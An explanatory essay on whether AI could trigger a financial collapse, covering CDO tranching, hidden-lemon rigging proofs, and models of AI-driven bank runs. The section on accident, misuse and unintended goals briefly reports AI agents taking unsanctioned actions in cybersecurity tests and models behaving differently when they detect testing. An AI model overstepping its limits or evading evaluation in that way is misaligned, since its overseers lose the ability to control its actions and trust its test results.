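# Could AI-built financial models and software cause an economic collapse?

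## The scenario and the financial terms it depends on

In November 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari described to The Guardian how artificial intelligence might cause a financial crisis. He called finance "the ideal field for AI because it's only data" and asked what would happen if AI systems gained more control over it and began to invent financial products. He compared such products to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans and give investors claims on them ranked by priority. Few people understood CDOs, Harari said, so governments regulated them inadequately, and the crisis of 2007–08 followed. He said AI could create products "orders of magnitude more complex" and leave the world with a financial system that no human can understand or regulate, so that nobody would understand a crisis when it came.

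Harari thought a financial crisis would not destroy civilisation, "at least not directly", though it might indirectly if it set off wars. He called the risk catastrophic but not existential. A month earlier, the British government had raised the possibility that an advanced AI could threaten human existence by controlling and manipulating financial systems.

Harari raised the idea again in December 2024, when he told Bruce Edwards of the International Monetary Fund's magazine that AIs could invent financial devices beyond human understanding. By September 2026 his forecast was firmer. He told the editor-in-chief of The Economist that AIs will take control of the financial system, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

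The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives a more detailed version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the central bankers' August meeting at Jackson Hole. He starts by contrasting asymmetric information, which economists have long studied, with a worse problem he calls "asymmetric understanding." Under asymmetric information, a seller knows a fact that the buyer does not, but both could discuss it in the same terms. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best picture of its opponent is systematically wrong. His example is a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game.

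Two of Brunnermeier's own examples show that opacity can be temporary or fairly harmless. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the logic of AlphaGo's move. Doctors used aspirin for about seven decades before anyone explained how it works, which did little harm because aspirin has stable effects and does not adapt to the people who study it. A trading program may adapt, so an unexplained program worries Brunnermeier more than an unexplained drug. He describes his scenario as speculative and extreme, and thinks AI's advantages for finance likely outweigh the dangers.

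### From an opaque product to a collapse

Between a product nobody understands and an economy in ruins lie several events, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. The product or software is opaque: its users and supervisors cannot work out how it will behave.
2. Many institutions adopt it. An opaque program at one small fund is that fund's problem.
3. They hold it with leverage, meaning borrowed money, so that modest losses become dangerous ones.
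4. It fails everywhere at once. Brunnermeier notes that a flaw in a widely used AI model would hit all its dependents simultaneously, unlike the failure of a single bank.
5. The authorities cannot contain the damage, either because they do not understand it or because their usual tools do not work on it.
6. Credit or payments to ordinary businesses and households dry up, and the economy collapses.

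The chain can break at any step. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 64 chance. Nobody knows the real odds, and estimating each step in isolation and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the steps are connected. For instance, opacity also makes containment harder, since a central bank that cannot tell why prices are falling will struggle to judge which firms deserve a rescue.

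### Accident, misuse and unintended goals

Harari's account does not explain why the AI's product or program would do harm. The simplest possibility is an accident in which a system follows a bad instruction from its owners. Brunnermeier imagines a firm that tells a trading system to earn the best return it can within a limit on value-at-risk, a standard measure of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The measure ignores how large those rare losses are. A trade that earns a little on 199 days and loses a fortune on the 200th could therefore stay within a limit on the loss expected to be exceeded on one day in 100. A system that searches hard enough for profit may find such trades without intending to deceive anyone.

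Misuse differs in that a person intends the result. Brunnermeier's main example is large traders who arrange their own risks so that a central bank has to support them. AI could help them plan and hide this better, and the central bank might recognise it only afterwards. The same tools make fraudulent products cheap to produce.

An AI might also pursue a goal that its owners did not intend. Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, so a system that learned to trade during decades of falling rates might have learned only to hold long-dated bonds. Throughout its training, this would have looked the same as pursuing the intended objective, good returns for the risk. When rates rose, the system would still trade competently, but it would use that skill to keep holding long-dated bonds as they lost value.

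In a more alarming variant, AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with limited human direction, overstep the limits set for them. Brunnermeier cites cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs with the AI providers' safeguards switched off. The tests show that capable agents can overstep their limits, but they provide little evidence of how often a trading agent would.

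The cause matters for prevention because someone reading a bad instruction might notice the flaw, whereas a goal that a system picked up in training isn't written down anywhere. Testing may miss such a goal too, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. Harari's scenario, as he told it in 2023, requires only an accident, not an AI with aims of its own.

### Leverage and fire sales

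In *Liquidity and financial cycles*, Adrian and Shin (2008) explain leverage using a balance sheet with assets of 100, funded by 90 of debt and 10 of the owner's money. Leverage is total assets divided by the owner's money, so here it is 10.

Suppose the owner is a fund, and prices fall by 5%. Its assets are now worth 95, but it still owes 90, so its own money has halved to 5. Its leverage has risen to 95/5, or 19. If its lenders or its own risk rules cap its leverage at 10, then 5 of its own money can support only 50 of assets. The fund must sell 45, nearly half of what it holds, and use the proceeds to repay debt.

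For one small fund in a liquid market, where owners can sell quickly without moving the price much, this hurts the fund but no one else. But if the selling pushes prices down another 2%, the fund's remaining 50 of assets become 49, its own money drops to 4, its leverage rises back above 12, and it must sell 9 more. Every other fund with the same assets also loses 2% on them and may have to sell as well. Economists call this a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and so forces others to sell. Once it has begun, it can continue without anyone making an error.

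Real firms have sometimes behaved more aggressively than this fund. Adrian and Shin found in American data from 1963 to 2006 that households mostly did not respond to changes in asset values, so their leverage rose as values fell. Commercial banks seemed to aim for a constant leverage ratio, like the fund above. Securities dealers and brokers, a group that includes the big Wall Street investment banks, cut their leverage when their assets shrank, which means selling even more than the fund would have to.

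Derivatives can also create leverage without a loan. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the value of something else, and it can give a large exposure for a small deposit. Money and Banking's *leverage and risk* describes a futures contract on $100,000 of ten-year US government debt, for which the Chicago Board of Trade required an initial deposit of $1,350. A 1.35% fall in the price would use up the deposit. A newly invented derivative could therefore bring both opacity and leverage into the financial system.

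### CDOs and tranches

A small example shows how the product in Harari's comparison works. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2011) describes a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million if the borrower repays and nothing if the borrower defaults. With a default rate of 10%, the pool should yield $90 million on average. The bank splits the pool into two ranked claims, or tranches. The senior tranche collects the first $80 million, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left. The junior tranche therefore takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

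If the defaults are independent, meaning that one borrower's default doesn't make another's more or less likely, the number of defaults follows the binomial distribution. With a default rate p, the chance of more than 20 defaults is the sum, for k from 21 to 100, of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of 100. At a default rate of 10%, this is about 0.08%, or roughly 1 in 1,200. This low probability is the reason for treating the senior tranche as very safe, and credit-rating agencies often rated such claims as highly as US government bonds.

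At a default rate of 15%, the chance that the senior tranche doesn't pay in full is about 6.6%. Arora and colleagues state that it would still pay in full with a probability of roughly 99.9%, but that figure belongs to the 10% case, and the correct one for 15% is about 93.4%. They use the 99.9% figure to argue that a buyer need not worry much about whether the true default rate is 10% or 15%, so the mistake weakens their argument. Part of it still holds, because when the senior tranche does fall short at 15%, it is usually by only a few mortgages, and the average loss is about $150,000 on $80 million. But underestimating the default rate by five percentage points means the probability of some loss is about eighty times higher than expected.

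Assuming that defaults are independent is much more dangerous. Suppose the average default rate is still 10%, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump in which each borrower has a 40% chance of defaulting, and otherwise that chance is about 6.7%. The chance that the senior tranche falls short is now about 10% instead of 0.08%. In a slump with 40 defaults, the pool pays $60 million and the senior investors lose a quarter of their money. A financial model, meaning a mathematical procedure that sets a price, a risk estimate or a trading decision, can therefore get the average default rate right and still underestimate the chance of a senior shortfall by a factor of more than a hundred. This product has only two tranches and one kind of loan, so a patient person can check it by hand.

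### Crash, systemic crisis and collapse

A sharp fall in asset prices, a financial crisis and an economic collapse have very different effects on output and jobs, but discussions of AI and finance often treat them as one event.

A market crash is a large fall in the prices of shares or other assets. In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa (2009) counted 232 stock-market crashes in 30 countries over about a century. They defined a crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation, sometimes spread over several years. In 161 of these cases there was no depression, and the economy shrank by about 1% on average. American shares lost 49% in 1973–74 and 42% in 2000–02, and each crash led to a recession but not a depression. The US crash of October 1987 is not included because the market showed no loss for the year as a whole.

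A systemic crisis damages the systems that handle lending and payments. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts a banking crisis as systemic only if there are significant signs of financial distress and the authorities intervene substantially. The 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse do not meet this definition. An earlier edition of the database estimated the median output loss from older crises at 20% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. That figure is the total shortfall from the previous trend over several years, so an economy could reach it without a sudden plunge by staying 5% below trend for four years.

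"Economic collapse" has no agreed definition. Barro and Ursúa call a fall in output or consumption per person of at least 10% a depression, and one of at least 25% a major depression. A 10% fall is a reasonable minimum for a collapse, though 25% is closer to what most people mean by the word. The deep American recession of 1982 was well short of that minimum, with output per person falling by about 3% and unemployment peaking at nearly 11%. The Great Depression was a collapse by this standard. The American economy shrank by 25% between 1929 and 1933, and by the usual estimate about a quarter of workers had no job at the worst point.

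How often a crash goes together with a depression depends heavily on what else is happening, as Barro and Ursúa's figures show.

| Circumstances of the stock-market crash | Chance of a decline of 10% or more | Chance of a decline of 25% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No war | 22% | 3% |
| No war, with a banking or currency crisis | 31% | 4% |
| No war, with a banking or currency crisis during worldwide distress | 46% | 8% |
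| War | 73% | 45% |

These are correlations, and share prices often fall because investors see a depression coming, so the table overstates the effect of a crash by itself. A crash caused by faulty software in an otherwise healthy economy would probably carry less risk than the first row shows. The risk is much greater if the failure reaches banks in many countries at once. Even then, fewer than one in ten peacetime crashes came with a decline on the scale of the American Great Depression.

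## Theory: can a financial product be built that no buyer can check?

Harari's scenario starts with a product that nobody understands. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the source of the mortgage pool described earlier, comes closest to proving that such products can exist. Arora and colleagues show how a bank could hide worthless loans in a set of CDOs. If a conjecture in computer science is true, no buyer with a real computer could find those loans in a reasonable time. The bank would not need AI to do this, and the products resemble ones that banks have sold.

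### The lemons problem

The argument builds on a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000, one car in five is a worthless "lemon", and only the seller knows which is which. A buyer choosing at random would pay at most $800. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market, and buyers leave too once they realise that only lemons remain. Trade can survive if buyers value a good car at least $200 more than its owner does, perhaps because the owner is moving away and needs cash. Arora and colleagues call this $200 gap the lemon cost.

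A bank selling mortgages resembles the car seller, since it knows more about its borrowers than investors do. In 2005 the economist Peter DeMarzo showed that tranching can remove most of the problem. If buyers of the earlier pool of 100 mortgages know only that the default rate is between 10% and 15%, the most pessimistic of them would pay $85 million. A bank whose true rate is 15% will sell the whole pool at that price, but a bank whose true rate is 10% would lose $5 million by doing so. It does better to sell the senior claim on the first $80 million and keep the junior tranche. Buyers can treat its willingness to keep the risky part as evidence of quality, because a bank with bad loans would rather sell it.

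The longer working-paper version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* includes an example of how much a CDO can save a seller. The seller values a dollar of future loan income at 90 cents, and a tenth of its loans are lemons. If it sells the loans directly to wary buyers, it loses about 6.2% of what a lemon-free portfolio would be worth. With the best tranched CDO, it loses 1%.

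DeMarzo's result covers a bank that puts all its loans into one CDO. Large banks sell many CDOs and can choose which loans go into each.

### A contract that is easy to write and hard to price

Some patterns are much easier to create than to find. Multiplying the primes 7,019 and 5,683 gives 39,888,977 and takes a minute on paper. Finding the two primes from the product takes far longer, and for a thousand-digit product of two similarly large primes, no known method would finish in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

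Arora and colleagues turn this into a derivative. The contract contains a very long number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the long number's factors. The seller chose the factors, so it can price the contract about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment. The buyer would have to factor the number first, and Arora and colleagues say that even Goldman Sachs would have no idea what to pay.

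That is a slight exaggeration. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so if the long number ends in 7, the buyer knows that its two prime factors end either in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9. A seller could make the contract as opaque as intended by using a middle digit of the factor instead of the last one.

Nobody sells such a contract, and most investors would avoid one with a thousand-digit number in its terms. The more important result is that a seller can get a similar effect with products that look like normal CDOs.

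### Rigging a set of CDOs

The proof uses letters for its quantities, but the following numbers fit its set-up.

1. A bank sorts its loans into 10,000 classes by location, credit score and so on, with 40 loans in each class.
2. In 200 of the classes, every loan will default. These are the lemons. In the other classes, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many there are.
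3. The bank builds 1,000 CDOs of 400 loans each, never putting two loans from one class into the same CDO. It publishes the full list of what each CDO contains.
4. Each CDO pays a fixed sum if at most 230 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise.

Without lemons, a CDO would have 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and would fail about 0.1% of the time. If the bank spreads its 8,000 lemon loans at random, each CDO gets about eight of them and the failure rate rises to 0.4%, or four CDOs in the whole set. But the bank can pack 120 lemons into each of 66 CDOs. Each of those will have about 260 defaults and will almost certainly fail. The expected number of failures then rises from 4 to about 67, even though the bank has sold the same loans.

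The trick works because random variation grows only with the square root of the pool's size. In a pool of 10,000 loans, the standard deviation is 50. If a CDO had the same safety margin of three standard deviations, it would be ruined if lemons made up 6% of this pool, compared with 30% of the pool of 400.

The buyer can draw a network with a dot for each class and each CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. If the bank assigned the loans at random, the lines are random too. If it rigged the CDOs, some group of classes and some group of CDOs have too many lines between them, a pattern computer scientists call a dense subgraph. Random assignment would almost never produce this pattern. A buyer with unlimited computing power could examine every possible group of 200 classes and safely pay full price if it found no dense subgraph. But there are about 10^424 possible groups,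 too many for any real buyer to check.

In this example, a buyer has an easy shortcut, which is to compare the CDOs in pairs. Two rigged CDOs share about 80 classes, compared with about 16 for two honest ones, and a laptop could check all half a million pairs in seconds. The working paper describes this method and several stronger ones, and it lists the conditions under which they all fail. Roughly, the bank has to draw its lemons from so many classes that rigged CDOs barely overlap more than honest ones do, which requires a far larger market than the one above.

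The proof is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the numbers of classes and CDOs grow without limit, but doesn't give a size at which hiding starts to work. Arora and colleagues concede that this makes their parameters hard to compare with those of real products. Keith Irwin, commenting on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that the team had not calculated how long the check would take for existing CDOs. Boaz Barak, one of Arora's co-authors, replied that they had not studied real products thoroughly, but that real-world complications should make the buyer's task harder. That is plausible for the contracts themselves, but it doesn't establish how long the check would take at the size of existing CDOs.

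The damage also depends on how the CDO pays out. The table gives the lemon cost, which here means the fall in the products' expected value when lemons are present and the bank places them as harmfully as it can without buyers detecting it. There are N classes, M CDOs and D loans in each CDO, and buyers expect an average of n lemon classes. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Product | Buyer who can rule out rigging | Buyer who cannot |
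| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans sold without a CDO | n | n |
| CDOs that pay all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) |
| CDOs with ordinary tranches | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) |
| All-or-nothing CDOs built from other CDOs | close to 0 | N/4 |

The proof takes N to be much larger than M. A rigged set of all-or-nothing CDOs is therefore worse for the buyer than buying the loans directly, including the lemons. With ordinary tranches, one default can never cost investors more than that one loan, so rigging removes some but not all of the protection. The last row describes a CDO of CDOs, or CDO-squared, where N/4 is everything the product promised to pay.

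The most striking result applies to all-or-nothing payoffs, which are much less common than ordinary tranches. Arora and colleagues reply that insurance on a pool of loans can behave like an all-or-nothing contract in practice, because even a small loss may bring a rating downgrade, a sudden drop in price and lawsuits.

### The assumption behind the proof

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell apart a random network and one in which somebody has planted a dense subgraph. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

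This assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which says that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. A problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in typical ones, and the buyer faces typical cases because the bank generates the network largely at random. CITP's post infers from the worst-case difficulty of finding dense subgraphs that the check is infeasible, an inference Barak corrected in the comments. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary that accompanied the article, warns that the assumption is less standard than P versus NP and might be false.

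The assumption that the problem is hard seems to have held so far. The best-studied related problem is finding a planted clique, a group of points in a random network that are all linked to one another. In a network of a million points where each pair has a 50% chance of a link, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 members. An exhaustive search can find a larger planted clique, but efficient methods need it to have on the order of 1,000 members, the square root of a million. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) presents faster methods at that scale. It reports that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for much smaller planted cliques, and that most researchers expect none.

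The link to CDOs is indirect. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites a series of proofs that finding planted dense subgraphs is at least as hard as finding planted cliques, but the proofs cover only certain ranges of parameters. The CDO argument depends on hardness in its own range of parameters, for a network with two kinds of points.

Some of the supporting evidence has weakened. Researchers often test whether simple statistics of a network, such as the number of triangles, can reveal a planted pattern. If they can't, a rule of thumb called the low-degree conjecture predicts that no efficient algorithm can. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how long it takes to recover a planted dense subgraph. Three months later, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) constructed patterns that the simple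 statistics miss but a fast algorithm finds. Mao's examples don't provide a way to find dense subgraphs, but they show that a pattern isn't necessarily hard to find just because simple statistics miss it.

AI has also begun to overturn assumptions of this kind. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a standard logic problem. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, so it has no practical use yet. An algorithm could also refute the dense-subgraph assumption without being of practical use to buyers. OpenAI's large release of mathematical results that month does not appear to have refuted that assumption, since none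 of the headings in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that work, names planted cliques or dense subgraphs.

### Detecting the fraud afterwards

In the working paper's basic model, a buyer who can't find the trap before the sale can easily detect it after the loans have defaulted. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, while in the numerical example the chance that all 40 loans in a good class default is about one in a trillion. The buyer can therefore tell which classes are lemons, and then only has to count how many of them each CDO contains. According to CITP's post, proving the trap in court after the defaults is impossible, but the working paper is more careful.

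The working paper makes detection hard by changing the model so that default rates vary between 20% and 80% in good classes and between 50% and 80% in bad ones. Bad classes are still worse on average, at 65% against 50%, but half the good classes have default rates in the same range. Finding the trap is then hard even after the defaults, provided that a further conjecture about dense subgraphs holds. Arora and colleagues claim only that buyers could not work out where the trap is; buyers might still notice that something is wrong with the set as a whole. Regulators could still have trouble proving a case, but the result is much more conditional than the claim that fraud would leave no trace.

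### Products that resist rigging

The bank can rig its CDOs only because it decides which loans go together. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, first presented in 2011, Zuckerman (2019) instead requires the bank to link loans to CDOs using a prescribed network, and any buyer can easily check that it did. The bank still chooses which loan goes at which point in the network. But the network is an expander, meaning that every small group of loans is spread over almost as many different CDOs as possible, so the bank can't concentrate the lemons in a few CDOs wherever it places them.

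Suppose each loan appears in d CDOs, and any small group of loans appears in at least d − Δ different CDOs per loan. Zuckerman proves that rearranging the lemons can change the value of a tranche by at most a fraction 2Δ/d of the simplest upper bound, which assumes the lemons do as much damage as possible. With d = 100 and Δ = 5, that fraction is 10%. The proof also allows defaults to depend on shared conditions such as the housing market, which the original rigging model did not.

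The seller could cheat more easily if it were instead required to mix the loans at random, though that rule sounds simpler. For example, a seller that derived the mixture from the current time could try many different times and use the most profitable one, which Zuckerman's network would prevent.

The guarantee holds only if the number of lemons multiplied by d is smaller than the number of CDOs. In the example above, 200 lemon classes each appear in 40 CDOs. That gives 8,000, but there are only 1,000 CDOs, so the guarantee would not apply. Zuckerman leaves CDO-squared products as an open problem. A CDO that nobody can rig can also still lose money. If every loan in the pool is a lemon, investors lose however the loans are arranged. Still, the paper shows that complexity does not always favour the seller, because a rule about how to build a product can be much easier to check than the product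 itself.

### Why buyers might hold a product they cannot value

Arora and colleagues' result is about cheated buyers and wrong prices. In their model, the bank gains what the buyers lose, nobody has borrowed to invest, and nobody has to sell in a hurry. For such products to cause a systemic crisis, many leveraged institutions would have to hold them at heavily inflated prices.

Buyers who know they can't check a product can pay less or refuse to buy it. In the working paper's example, a seller offering many CDOs would lose about 2% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio if buyers could rule out rigging. Buyers who can't rule it out assume the worst, and the loss rises to about 8.5%, close to the 9% cost of selling nothing. That figure assumes the seller's payoff is at the top of the range that buyers consider possible. If it is in the middle, the loss is about 7.5%, which is still worse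 than the 6.2% cost of selling the loans directly, so an honest bank would do better not to create the CDOs. The harm in this case is that the market shrinks or never develops, and a product that few people buy is unlikely to bring down the financial system.

This defence works only if buyers realise what they don't know, and a rating can keep them from realising it. Arora and colleagues note that rating agencies at the time used fairly simple simulations, which generate many random scenarios and count how often a product loses money. These simulations do not test for dense subgraphs. An investor who trusts the rating will pay full price for a rigged product and may feel safe borrowing against it.

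It isn't enough for the average buyer to be cautious, either. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier finding that sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product could easily differ by 17%. The buyer with the highest estimate is the most likely to buy it, so the products collect on the balance sheets of the buyers who overvalue them most.

A bank that knows which model its customers use can also test thousands of product designs against that model and sell the ones it overvalues. This doesn't depend on an unsolved problem in computer science. If many institutions rely on the same model, they will all overvalue the same products, which could lead to Harari's scenario more directly than a hidden subgraph could.

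Some deceptions are even simpler. Arora and colleagues recount the American securities regulator's allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor help choose the mortgages for a product called Abacus, which the investor was betting against. The buyers did not know this, and they lost almost $1 billion within months.

### Would AI help sellers or buyers more?

AI adds little to the rigging itself, because a bank that knows which classes are lemons can do it with a random number generator. But AI could help the bank better predict which loans will fail, and the bank has the borrowers' files to train it on. AI could also make writing complicated contracts and searching for weaknesses in the buyers' models much cheaper.

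Buyers would gain from AI too. It could read contracts that no analyst has time for and run the stronger detection methods that rating agencies did not use. Better predictions of default would help even more. A buyer who can identify most of the lemon classes can count the lemons in each CDO without having to solve the hard problem.

If the dense-subgraph assumption is true, more computing power would not enable a buyer without that knowledge to find a well-hidden trap. Access to data may matter more than computing power. Every detection method in the working paper requires a complete list of the contents of each of the seller's products, and Arora and colleagues note that the derivatives market was not that transparent. An AI system can't compare CDOs whose contents it hasn't seen. AI probably helps buyers more than sellers when the products' contents are public and the difficulty is the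 volume of material, and helps sellers more when the important information is private.

The seller in this theory is a bank, and neither Arora and colleagues nor Zuckerman gives an example of an AI-designed product. Such an example wouldn't necessarily support Harari's scenario. If an AI sorted ordinary mortgages into ordinary tranches, an analyst could still check the result. The worrying case would be a product that many institutions hold with borrowed money and can value only with the model that designed it.

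## Theory: how fast and similar machines make runs more likely

A product that nobody can value may do little harm until there is a run, when many holders withdraw or sell at once because each expects the others to do so. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) model how AI could change runs. The AI in their model decides for an investor whether to withdraw or sell, but doesn't design products.

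### Run or stay

Danielsson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, which is the one the model describes, they care most about survival.

Each investor chooses to run or stay. Running pays zero. Staying costs c, for instance the interest on a loan that finances the position, and brings in b if there is no crisis. Since b is larger than c, an investor who stays gains b − c if there is no crisis and loses c if there is one. The strength of the system is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. If the strength is 0.4, a crisis occurs when at least 40% run.

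Suppose c is 1 and b is 2, so staying either gains 1 or loses 1. If everyone knows that the strength is 0.4, each investor should do what they expect the others to do. Either everyone stays or everyone runs, depending on which they all expect.

In 1998 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found a way to get a single prediction, and Danielsson and Uthemann adapt their method. Each investor has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the system's strength and runs if that estimate is below a cutoff. An investor exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, so considers any share of investors leaving, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. If the strength is s, the chance that too few leave to cause a crisis is also s, and staying earns b × s − c on average, which is zero when s = c/b.

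This ratio is the critical threshold, 0.5 in the example. Systems weaker than this suffer a successful run, and stronger ones survive. A system with strength 0.45 fails, even though it would have survived if 60% of investors had stayed.

### Better information

AI can often process data better than people, so Danielsson and Uthemann assume that it gives investors more accurate private estimates. This changes how many investors run, but it doesn't move the threshold, because c/b doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates are.

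Suppose each investor's estimate of the system's strength can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and investors run if their estimate is below 0.5. If the true strength is 0.55, a quarter of them run needlessly and the system survives. If it is 0.45, three-quarters run and the system fails. When the largest possible error is only 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45.

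AI can therefore stabilise a system that is still above the threshold, since fewer investors leave by mistake. But when a run does come, every investor leaves, and there is less warning. With the less accurate estimates, the share of investors leaving grows gradually as the strength falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while with the more accurate ones it jumps from zero to 100% between 0.51 and 0.49. A central bank that watches withdrawals for signs of trouble would see almost no withdrawals until the run was under way.

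### Shared information

So far the investors' errors have been independent. AI systems may make the same errors, because they have similar designs and learn from overlapping data, much of it from vendors such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global. Danielsson adds that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and that freely downloadable models learn from much the same data. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) had already argued in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* that AI would favour standardised, closely similar models. Investors with diverse views absorb shocks, because some buy while others sell.

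In the model, information that everyone can see also tells each investor what the others know. If it is accurate enough compared with the private estimates, both a run and calm are possible, as when everyone knows that the strength is 0.4. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) explains that a threshold in such models meets two conditions. The investor at the cutoff is indifferent between running and staying, and the run is just large enough to succeed. For there to be only one threshold, a further condition must also hold.

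In the textbook version, where errors follow the normal distribution, the condition for a single threshold is that the typical private error is at most about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. With a public error of 0.1, the limit is 0.025, so a private error of 0.02 gives one threshold. If AI halves both errors, the limit drops to about 0.006 but the private error drops only to 0.01, so a second outcome becomes possible.

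AI that improved only the private estimates would have the opposite effect, so two of the paper's mechanisms partly work against each other. But if investors' tools rely on the same data, AI probably improves the shared information too. The example suggests that equal improvements to both are enough to create a second outcome.

A second possible outcome doesn't necessarily mean more runs. At a strength of 0.4, a run is certain in the model with only private information, but with shared information everyone might stay instead. The model doesn't determine which will happen. Danielsson's slides also describe two possible outcomes when one AI system withdraws money, others treat the resulting price movement as news, and over time they learn to respond to each other without communicating. Together, they might absorb a shock or amplify it. Danielsson thinks similar models make amplification more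 likely, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the formula.

### Speed

AI can also complete a sale or withdrawal faster than a person. Danielsson and Uthemann model this by assuming that AI investors who try to get out always succeed, while humans succeed only with probability p. A human who fails ends up in the same position as one who stayed.

The result is easiest to derive by counting only completed exits as weakening the system. Let m be the share of investors that are AI. If everyone tries to leave, all of the AI investors and a fraction p of the humans succeed, so the share that gets out is (1 − m)p + m. An investor at the cutoff regards every amount of exit between zero and this maximum as equally likely. The threshold is then:

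threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

The table uses c/b = 0.5.

| Share of AI investors | Threshold if 60% of humans get out | Threshold if 95% of humans get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a system has strength 0.35 and 60% of humans get out. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.30, so the system survives. If AI replaces half of the investors, the threshold rises to 0.40 and the same system fails, because investors have more reason to fear that others will get out, and so more reason to run.

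How many extra crises this would cause depends on how strong real systems are, which Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate. If strength were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing all the humans with AI would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 1.35, the chance would rise from zero to 15%.

The right-hand column of the table shows that speed matters much less if people can already get out quickly, as they often can. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) note in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* that depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. Conventional trading programs are even faster. But Danielsson and Uthemann argue that such programs typically trade one security or a few closely related ones, while AI could act across many markets. That difference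 may be important, but the formula doesn't include it.

The paper also describes a race in which the first to leave gets the best price. Danielsson's example is Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. The formula leaves this race out too, since an investor who runs gets zero whether they are first or last. A reward for leaving early would give investors another reason to run, so the formula may understate the effect of speed.

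### Wrong-way risk

In banking, wrong-way risk means that a bank's exposure to a customer grows as the customer becomes less likely to pay. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to trust in AI. A firm first gives an AI system simple, repetitive tasks. When the system does these well, the firm trusts it with more important decisions, until it helps make decisions that could determine whether the firm survives a crisis. Managers may promise to keep humans in charge of those decisions, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt the promise will last if competitors gain an advantage by removing people.

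The system's good record comes from ordinary days, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a crisis. Data on crises is also scarce. Danielsson and colleagues calculated in 2017 that a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis about once every 42 years. Pooling the 35 countries that were members at the time would give only about 40 crises in half a century, and many of those were part of the 2008 crisis.

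More data of the usual kind might not help much, because crises differ in their details. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the authorities learned only after 2008 how important it was that banks had put subprime mortgages into structured products and kept some of the riskiest claims. Past data also can't show how the next government or central bank will respond. Officials often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and may not know what they would do.

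Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that neural networks cannot learn anything that is not in a dataset is too strong, because a system can combine familiar facts in a new way. Danielsson and colleagues conceded in 2017 that a suitably instructed AI might have noticed in 2007 how fragile CDOs were, though they thought it unlikely to connect all the relevant facts. They expected human supervisors to do better because people know history and can reason about theory. That argument is weaker now that AI models can draw on both, and human supervisors also missed the danger in 2007.

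The part of the argument about trust is stronger. A firm can trust an AI system too much in a crisis, even if the system would do no worse than a person, because the firm takes hundreds of successful ordinary days as evidence of how the system will perform in a crisis. If many firms make this mistake with similar systems, their errors will happen at the same time.

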